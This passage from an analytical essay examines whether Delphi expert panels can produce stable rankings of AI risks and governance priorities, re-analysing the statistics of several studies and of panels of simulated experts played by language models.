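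Removing experts according to how they joined the study would also be a useful test of the ranking. At most 163 of the 272 came through direct invitations and referrals from colleagues. The rest nominated themselves on a public form or responded to outreach through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts. This may not affect the order of the risks if volunteers are more worried about all of them, but it may if they are more worried only about some, such as misalignment.

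### A ranking that looks random

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, studied the future of European AI governance with a much smaller panel. They used a Policy Delphi, a variant meant to bring out disagreements rather than produce consensus. Of the 203 people they invited, 22 answered the first round in spring 2024 and 19 answered the second. Only 12 answered both, so the panel totaled 29 experts. The second round had new questions, so nobody reconsidered an earlier answer.

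In the first round of Ojanen and colleagues' study, 21 experts ranked five aspects of AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5. The researchers added up the ranks, so a lower total means a higher priority.

| Aspect | Sum of ranks | Median rank | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness | 59 | 2 | 4 |
| Access to computing power and data | 63 | 3 | 2 |
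| Safety of advanced AI models | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| Concentration of power | 64 | 3 | 2 |
| Citizen participation | 66 | 3 | 3 |

If everyone had ranked the aspects at random, each total would average 63. Kendall's W for these totals is 0.006, below the average of 0.048 for random rankings by 21 people. Random rankings would produce totals at least this uneven about 97% of the time.

A single expert could have moved citizen participation from last place to first. If an expert who ranked transparency first and citizen participation last had swapped them, the totals would have been 63 for transparency and 62 for citizen participation. The ranking therefore provides no evidence that the panel preferred technical measures to citizen participation. Ojanen and colleagues may still be right in suggesting that experts who have to choose might prefer technical measures because those seem more feasible.

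It also doesn't show that the experts were indifferent. Transparency's interquartile range of 4 means that at least a quarter of them ranked it first and at least a quarter ranked it last. Adding the ranks hid that split. By contrast, at least half the panel ranked the safety of advanced models third.

A second ranking question, on seven emerging issues, produced a little more agreement. Its W was 0.08, which random rankings would reach about 12% of the time. The clearest result was the last-place ranking of the concern that regulation might stifle innovation. But only two of the 22 first-round respondents worked in industry, and Ojanen and colleagues say the panel's makeup may explain this result.

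The experts complained that the ranking questions were difficult and that many options seemed equally important, so Ojanen and colleagues used only ratings in the second round. They also discarded a first-round rating question because some people had treated it as a ranking and used each number once. Mixing the two formats creates this risk, since a panelist who has just ranked one list may rank the next one too.

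The second-round ratings support a somewhat firmer order. When 18 experts rated what would keep EU AI regulation effective as technology changes, enforcement resources had the highest mean, at 4.44 out of 5. Updating the rules came second at 3.94, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, came last at 3.39. If the ratings are treated as independent, enforcement resources lead sandboxes by 3.4 standard errors but lead updating the rules by only 1.6.

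Another of their findings doesn't depend on how the policies are ranked. Experts rated new forms of citizen participation at 4.14 for desirability but only 2.82 for probability, and strong global AI governance at 4.38 and 2.91. With about 21 people answering, gaps of this size are around five standard errors. Even a panel far too small to rank five priorities can therefore show clearly that experts consider some outcomes more desirable than likely.

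### When the researchers give up on exact ranks

In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) used a Delphi study to identify the most pressing ethical issues in AI and the best ways to address them. The study was part of the EU-funded SHERPA project and ran from October 2019 to October 2020. The researchers invited 231 experts and received 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in the three rounds.

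In the first round, experts listed issues in their own words, and lack of transparency came up most often. In the second round, misuse of data ranked first for the number of people affected, bias and discrimination for significance, and job losses for public attention. These criteria measure different things, so no single ranking could represent them all.

The second round also covered 52 possible responses to these issues, from new laws to education campaigns. Experts rated each response from 1 to 5 on desirability, feasibility and probability, and Stahl and colleagues averaged the three scores. Each expert had to give 156 ratings, in addition to rating the issues, and the researchers think this effort reduced the number of replies.

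The researchers calculated confidence intervals of 0.14 to 0.2 points. Many of the scores were less than 0.15 points apart, so they concluded that the data did not support an exact ranking and reported groups instead. This was sensible, but the order still mattered because only the 15 highest-scoring measures went on to the third round. A tiny difference around 15th place could decide whether experts had a chance to vote for a measure.

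In that final round, 43 experts each chose up to three of the 15 measures. Systematic testing of AI systems came first with 16 votes, or only 37% of the panel, followed by guidelines and toolkits for developers with 13 and stakeholder dialogue with 10. If everyone had chosen at random, the votes would have been this uneven about one time in twenty. The result is therefore some evidence that the experts shared preferences, but very little evidence for the order of the top few measures.

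Education and investigative journalism were among the most highly rated measures in the second round, but they received only six and five votes in the third. Specific technical measures tended to do better in the vote than in the ratings. The change of question may explain this, because a measure can be desirable, feasible and likely without being anyone's first choice. The change of respondents may also matter, since at least 17 of the 43 people who answered in the third round had not given a usable answer in the second. Because the answers were anonymous, Stahl and colleagues could not follow individuals between rounds.

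They attribute the lack of clear priorities to the breadth of the term "AI" and to how its problems and remedies depend on one another. Both explanations are plausible, but even if neither were true, 26 people rating 52 closely matched measures probably would not have produced a clear order.

### The studies side by side

| Study and list | Panel | Raters per item | Scale | Aggregation rule | Checks reported |
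|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, severity | 272 | 34 to 163 | 100 points over five levels | Mean severity | Intervals for each risk, minimum of 10 raters |
| Saeri and colleagues, top concerns | 272 | About 213 | Choose up to 3 of 24 | Share naming the risk | Comparison with the severity order |
| Ojanen and colleagues, ranked aspects | 29 | 21 | Rank from 1 to 5 | Sum of ranks | Medians and measures of spread |
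| Ojanen and colleagues, rated policies | 29 | 18 or 19 | 1 to 5 | Sum of ratings | Measures of spread, new and returning experts compared |
| Stahl and colleagues, rated measures | 26 in this round | Up to 26 | 1 to 5 on three criteria | Mean of the three criteria | Confidence intervals, groups instead of ranks |
| Stahl and colleagues, final vote | 43 in this round | 43 | Choose up to 3 of 15 | Number of votes | None |

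The two smaller studies seem to contradict each other on regulation. In Ojanen and colleagues' panel, 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and enforcement was the top priority. In Stahl and colleagues' study, no legislative measure reached the top 15. The panels were different, and opinion may have changed between 2020 and 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act. Stahl and colleagues also averaged desirability with feasibility and probability, which lowers the score of any measure that experts want but don't expect to see. Across all 52 measures, desirability averaged 3.99 and probability 3.21, and experts rated some measures, including human rights enforcement, as more desirable than feasible. Ranking the same answers by desirability alone might have placed legislation higher.

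## Does a stable ranking make expert priorities reliable?

A ranking can pass every check described so far and still be wrong. Removing experts, resampling them and rescoring their answers all reuse the same people's opinions, so none of these checks can detect a mistake that most of the panel shares. Such a mistake can come from how the experts were recruited or from sources that the whole field has read, and Delphi feedback can then hide it by moving the experts' answers closer together.

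### Who joins the panel

Suppose half the experts in a field study catastrophic risks, and on average they rate AI misalignment 1.0 point above discrimination. The other half study present-day harms and rate discrimination 1.4 points above misalignment. Across the whole field, discrimination leads by 0.2 points. If the first group is twice as likely to accept an invitation, it will make up two-thirds of the panel, and misalignment will lead by 0.2.

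As in the earlier example of engineers and lawyers, a larger panel makes this worse. If the difference between an expert's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a panel of 30 ranks misalignment first 77% of the time, and a panel of 300 does so 99% of the time. Misalignment would also rank first in about 99% of bootstrap draws from a typical panel of 300, which would look like strong evidence for the ranking even though it is wrong.

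In this example, a different priority ranks first once one group is 1.4 times as likely to join as the other. Conveners who record each expert's specialism can correct for this by weighting the groups. But there is no register of AI experts, so choosing the weights requires judgment. Weighting also fails if the most worried people within each specialism are the most likely to volunteer. This may have happened in the MIT study by Saeri and colleagues, where many of the experts nominated themselves.

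Deciding who counts as an expert can matter as much as who replies. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) compared six senior experts in strength training with eight less experienced practitioners who would have met the usual criteria for a Delphi panel. The senior experts chose 4 or 5 out of 5 for 82% of their ratings, while the practitioners chose 3 for 38% of theirs. Speed and Metwally concluded that including less experienced people could distort the results. That may be right, but the comparison is partly circular because they chose the senior experts for their practical, context-dependent reasoning, then judged both groups' answers by how much of that reasoning the answers contained.

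### Errors that experts share

Suppose each expert's rating of an item differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. (In the earlier formula for reversals, ρ was the correlation between one expert's ratings of two items.) The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

Suppose each of n experts gives a rating with error variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's mean rating is then σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, whereas with independent errors it would be σ²/n. The panel therefore carries as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent experts. With ρ = 0.1, 100 experts are equivalent to about nine independent experts, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than ten.

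| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 30 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 19 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The usual standard error doesn't reflect shared error because it is calculated from the differences between experts, which a shared error doesn't affect. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the standard error calculated for a panel of 100 would be about 0.09, but the panel's mean would typically be 0.33 from the truth.

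Nobody can calculate ρ for future AI risks, because that would require knowing the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a rough comparison from language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human answers to each. Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority as an error and estimated that ten people provided as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. That implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, because some sentences mislead many people at once. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore not extreme. AI specialists who read the same papers and attend the same conferences could easily share more of their errors than strangers judging sentences do.

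A shared error changes a ranking only if it affects some risks more than others. If alarming news leads all experts to rate all 24 risks half a point too high, the gaps between risks stay the same, and so does their order. But a wave of stories about deepfakes that raises only the ratings for disinformation moves that risk up the list. For a ranking, the relevant correlation is therefore between experts' errors about the gap between two risks. It may be much smaller than the correlation between their errors about either risk.

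Thresholds are sensitive to errors that leave a ranking unchanged. If the experts in the MIT study overestimated every chance of catastrophe by a factor of two, halving the estimates would not change their order, but three of the five risks with the highest mean severity would fall below the 10% threshold under business as usual.

Expert groups can give different estimates but still rank items in much the same order. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) re-examined the malware workshop whose two groups had given such different estimates. Across five hacking tasks, the groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but both generally gave higher probabilities for harder tasks. However, the tasks had a fairly obvious order of difficulty, and AI risks have no such order to guide experts.

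### What feedback does to the spread

Suppose five experts rate an item 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5. After seeing the mean of 4, each moves halfway towards it. The mean stays at 4, but the standard error falls from 0.55 to 0.27, even though the experts have learned nothing new about the item. Making the panel four times as large would reduce the standard error by about the same amount.

The mean moves only if some experts revise more than others. If the expert who answered 2 changes to 4 and everyone else keeps the same rating, the mean rises to 4.4. This improves the estimate if that expert had misunderstood the item, and worsens it if that expert alone knew of a serious objection. Whether Delphi feedback produces accuracy or conformity therefore depends on which experts change their ratings.

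Dalkey's almanac experiments support both views. Among the questions whose group median changed after feedback, 64% became more accurate. If the questions were independent, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 700 times. But Dalkey also noticed excessive convergence, which suggests conformity. His questions were factual, so a student who knew the answer had a reason to keep it, whereas experts rating the severity of an unprecedented risk have less basis for resisting the group.

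Human experts also converge when they estimate AI risks. Lorenz and Fritz analysed a two-round study of how language models might help ransomware gangs, and their measure of spread within the human panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55. If the standard error shrank in proportion, a second-round interval would be a quarter narrower than a first-round one, the same reduction as would be expected from adding three-quarters more experts. Nobody knows whether the estimates improved. The experts' written reasons help little, because they seldom mention the panel mean even though the experts moved towards it. An experiment that showed some experts only the group's numbers and others only its reasons would be more informative.

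In their two studies of fitness training, Speed and Metwally avoided the problem by using a single round, so that experts would not feel pushed to agree. The experts therefore could not correct one another, and the studies do not meet the minimum definition of a Delphi study given in the first section.

### Panels of simulated experts

If human experts are scarce and influence one another, conveners might use language models instead. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered human experts the most valid source of risk estimates, but thought simulated experts could supplement or replace them in a structured process such as Delphi.

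In December 2025, Khan and Prithula described such a process in *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi* and tried it on one question about AI in education. Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 gave each of six things that regulation should protect, such as students, data and schools, a score from 5 to 10 for how much protection it deserves. Each model then received the others' anonymous scores and reasons and could revise its own. Kendall's W was 0.984 in the first round and 0.996 in the second. Khan and Prithula did not compare the results with a human panel's. They recommend the method for early scoping, with human experts checking the results.

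The revisions look more like conformity than learning. One model kept all its scores, and the other two revised theirs until they matched it on four of the six items. One revised answer includes the phrase "I accept the consensus view", though others cite specific arguments.

Agreement in the first round was probably also lower than reported. One model's revision notes list its earlier scores as 9 for society, 8 for the quality of knowledge, 7 for institutions, 6 for data and 5 for educational processes. The results table assigns the same five scores to different items. The reasons the model gave in the first round fit the notes better. For example, the reason printed beside "data" is about schools. With the scores from the notes, W drops from 0.98 to 0.87, and the study's measure of agreement on the scores themselves drops from 0.92 to 0.75. The order of the averages stays the same, but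 the quality of knowledge leads society by 0.17 points instead of 0.83.

In August 2025, Speed and Metwally tested a mixed design in which Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized the evidence and a small human panel supplied judgment. They first checked whether the model could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines, on topics such as insomnia and concussion, using only evidence that was public at the time. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions in their results section, but 84% of 32 in their discussion. The model may also have learned some of the conclusions directly, because telling it to use only older sources doesn't remove later ones from its training data.

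For their next test, they avoided that problem by recruiting six sleep specialists to rate 20 statements about insomnia. The model's rating was on the same side as most of the specialists' ratings for 19 of them. The exception was about a newer class of sleeping drugs, which the model endorsed based on short-term evidence, while the specialists worried about long-term data and prescribing limits. Unlike the specialists, the model never gave reasons based on experience or practicality. Agreement about which statements are true is a weaker result than a matching priority list, because two panels can endorse all 20 statements and still rank them in opposite orders.

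Tests of language models against human panels, published in 2026, had mixed results. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) repeated a study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology. In 2024, they put each question to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3, five times at each of three levels of randomness. The experts had reached consensus on 78% of the questions, and the models did so on 83% to 100%, depending on the model and setting. Llama 3 reached 100% at a setting that makes its output nearly deterministic, so five similar answers were almost guaranteed. At best, a model's median answer matched the experts' median on only 47% of the questions. Pantanowitz and colleagues rightly warn that the models' greater consensus reflects internal consistency, not validity.

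Lorenz and Fritz used newer models and got better results. Each of their panels consisted of five expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by one model. When the panels predicted how well AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one human group on average, much closer than the two human groups were to each other. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates but ranked the tasks in the same order. Both models did worse at predicting sea level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, their medians were about half the human experts' median.

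The personas added little variety. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 points after it. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

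Even agreement between different models can be misleading. One ransomware question was about the size of a payment once a victim decides to pay. It included a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five personas on each of the two models mistakenly multiplied these numbers and started from $165,000. Dropping any one persona would have left most of the panel making the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

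Kohli found that nine models from seven developers provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, because their errors on one set of language questions had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. Models from different companies shared almost as many errors as models from the same company. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

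*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges by a similar measure. The same models reproduced the distribution of human answers about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers would. Replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different errors made the panel more varied and slightly more accurate.

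These figures come from language tasks and may not carry over to risk ratings, but the underlying problem probably does, because the models learn from much of the same text. For that reason, *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* did not treat its 11 models as 11 independent samples. Simulated panels seem most useful for piloting a questionnaire, since they can expose ambiguous questions before human experts see them.

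### Choosing three of 24 risks

A funder who can support work on three of the 24 risks in the MIT study could use the exact ranks, a tier or a threshold. Using the exact ranks by mean severity, the funder would choose dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, and would exclude power centralization by 0.02 points. A top tier might contain all five risks that lie within 0.05 points of one another, so the funder would have to choose among them on other grounds. Under business as usual, 18 risks meet the 10% threshold, far more than the funder can support. Under pragmatic mitigations, five meet it, but two of those are not among the five most severe.

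Ranking two close items in the wrong order often matters little. The expected loss from choosing the higher-ranked item is the true gap between the two multiplied by the chance of a reversal. With ten experts and a gap of 0.3 points, the expected loss is 0.3 × 25%, or 0.075 points. Because reversals become rarer as the gap grows, the expected loss is never more than about 0.17 times the standard error of the difference, or 0.044 points for 30 experts under the assumptions used earlier.

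This reassuring result assumes that chance is the only source of error and that a one-point difference means the same thing anywhere on the scale. If a catastrophe is thousands of times worse than an ordinary accident, two risks with nearly equal mean ratings could differ greatly in expected harm. A narrow lead can also matter more to applicants than to the funder. If the third grant goes to competitive dynamics because of a 0.02-point lead, the funder may lose almost nothing, but everyone working on power centralization loses the whole grant. Splitting the money across the tier would avoid that, as long as smaller grants could still fund useful work.

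The order of two risks stops mattering if a grant would reduce one of them by a much larger proportion than the other. Suppose one grant would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by one-hundredth of its current level, and another would cut the chance from power centralization by three-hundredths. Given the panel's estimates of 16.6% and 18.0%, the first grant would lower the chance by 0.17 percentage points and the second by 0.54. The second grant would still be well ahead if the two estimates were swapped. Competitive dynamics would also be a better choice than dangerous capabilities, which the panel put at 21.5%, if a grant reduced the risk from competitive dynamics by a proportion at least 1.3 times as large. The MIT study did not estimate how much a grant could reduce each risk, so its ranking alone can't determine which one to fund.

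Tiers suit this kind of decision because they let decision-makers also weigh cost and tractability, but they can hide real differences. Dangerous capabilities and false information would share the top tier by mean severity, although the panel gave dangerous capabilities a clearly higher chance of catastrophe. A threshold is more useful when the number of choices isn't fixed. A regulator that requires a safety plan for every risk above 10% needs to know whether a risk is at 8% or 12%, but not its rank.

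### Reusing the ratings to find gaps in US policy

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (September 2026) shows how a panel's judgments carry over into later work. It compared 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and adopted, with the Delphi panel's ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each of the 24 risks. For each sector and risk, it converted the vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. The panel rated finance's vulnerability to fraud 5 out of 5, which converts to 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.80. A rating of 4 would have made the gap 0.55.

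Finance had the largest overall gap between vulnerability and mentions. The experts' median rating of its vulnerability was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad type of risk mention the sector. When the study left out AI welfare, which none of the documents mention, finance stayed first and two neighbouring sectors in the ranking swapped places. A second test changed the weight given to brief mentions in a combined measure of breadth and detail, and health care swapped places with national security.

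Neither test changed the experts' ratings. Recomputing the gaps with resampled experts would show how much finance's position depends on who took part. Comparing ratings from people inside and outside finance would test one possible selection bias. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence the data collection or analysis. The comparison reuses the panel's ratings, so it can't independently support them, and three members of the Delphi study's core team also worked on it.

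The main uncertainty comes from the document collection rather than the ranking. The collection leaves out most general laws, and such laws already regulate banks heavily. The comparison includes this caveat, and the only recommendation based on it is further investigation. Checking whether existing financial law covers AI fraud would be worthwhile whether finance ranked first or third. The exact order would matter much more if Congress instead wrote new rules for one sector at a time, starting at the top of the list.

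### Is an unstable list better than no list?

Without a ranked list, decision-makers usually set priorities by their own impressions or the advice of whichever expert they happen to know. Averaging a panel's answers has a mathematical advantage over asking one expert. The squared error of the panel's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose three experts put the gap between two items at 0, 1 and 2 points, and the true gap is 0.5. Their squared errors average 0.92, while the squared error of their mean is 0.25. The mean's squared error can never exceed the members' average, even when they share a bias.

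A panel's majority answer can be less accurate than its best member's. On one of Kohli's sets of questions, the best single model was right 84% of the time, while the majority of the nine models was right 78% of the time. But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best model, and a funder choosing among AI experts doesn't have those answers.

An unbiased panel of ten produces an unstable list, but it puts two items with a true gap of 0.3 points in the wrong order only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the example of biased recruitment, the list from 300 experts was much more stable but did far worse than a coin toss, because its bias was larger than the true gap between the items.

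A funder who relies on unstructured judgment but reads the same papers as the panel may well share its bias, without the benefit of averaging over many people. Dalkey's small experiment favouring questionnaires over face-to-face discussion is only weak evidence here, because it used students and factual questions, and nobody can yet repeat it with AI priorities.

The better argument for a structured list is that other people can find its mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz could trace the ransomware error because they had a record of the reasoning, and readers can spot the misplaced scores from Khan and Prithula's printed revision notes. Other people can't check a funder's private impression this way. Much of this advantage is lost when a summary leaves out the supporting numbers, as the web summary of the 76 research areas did.
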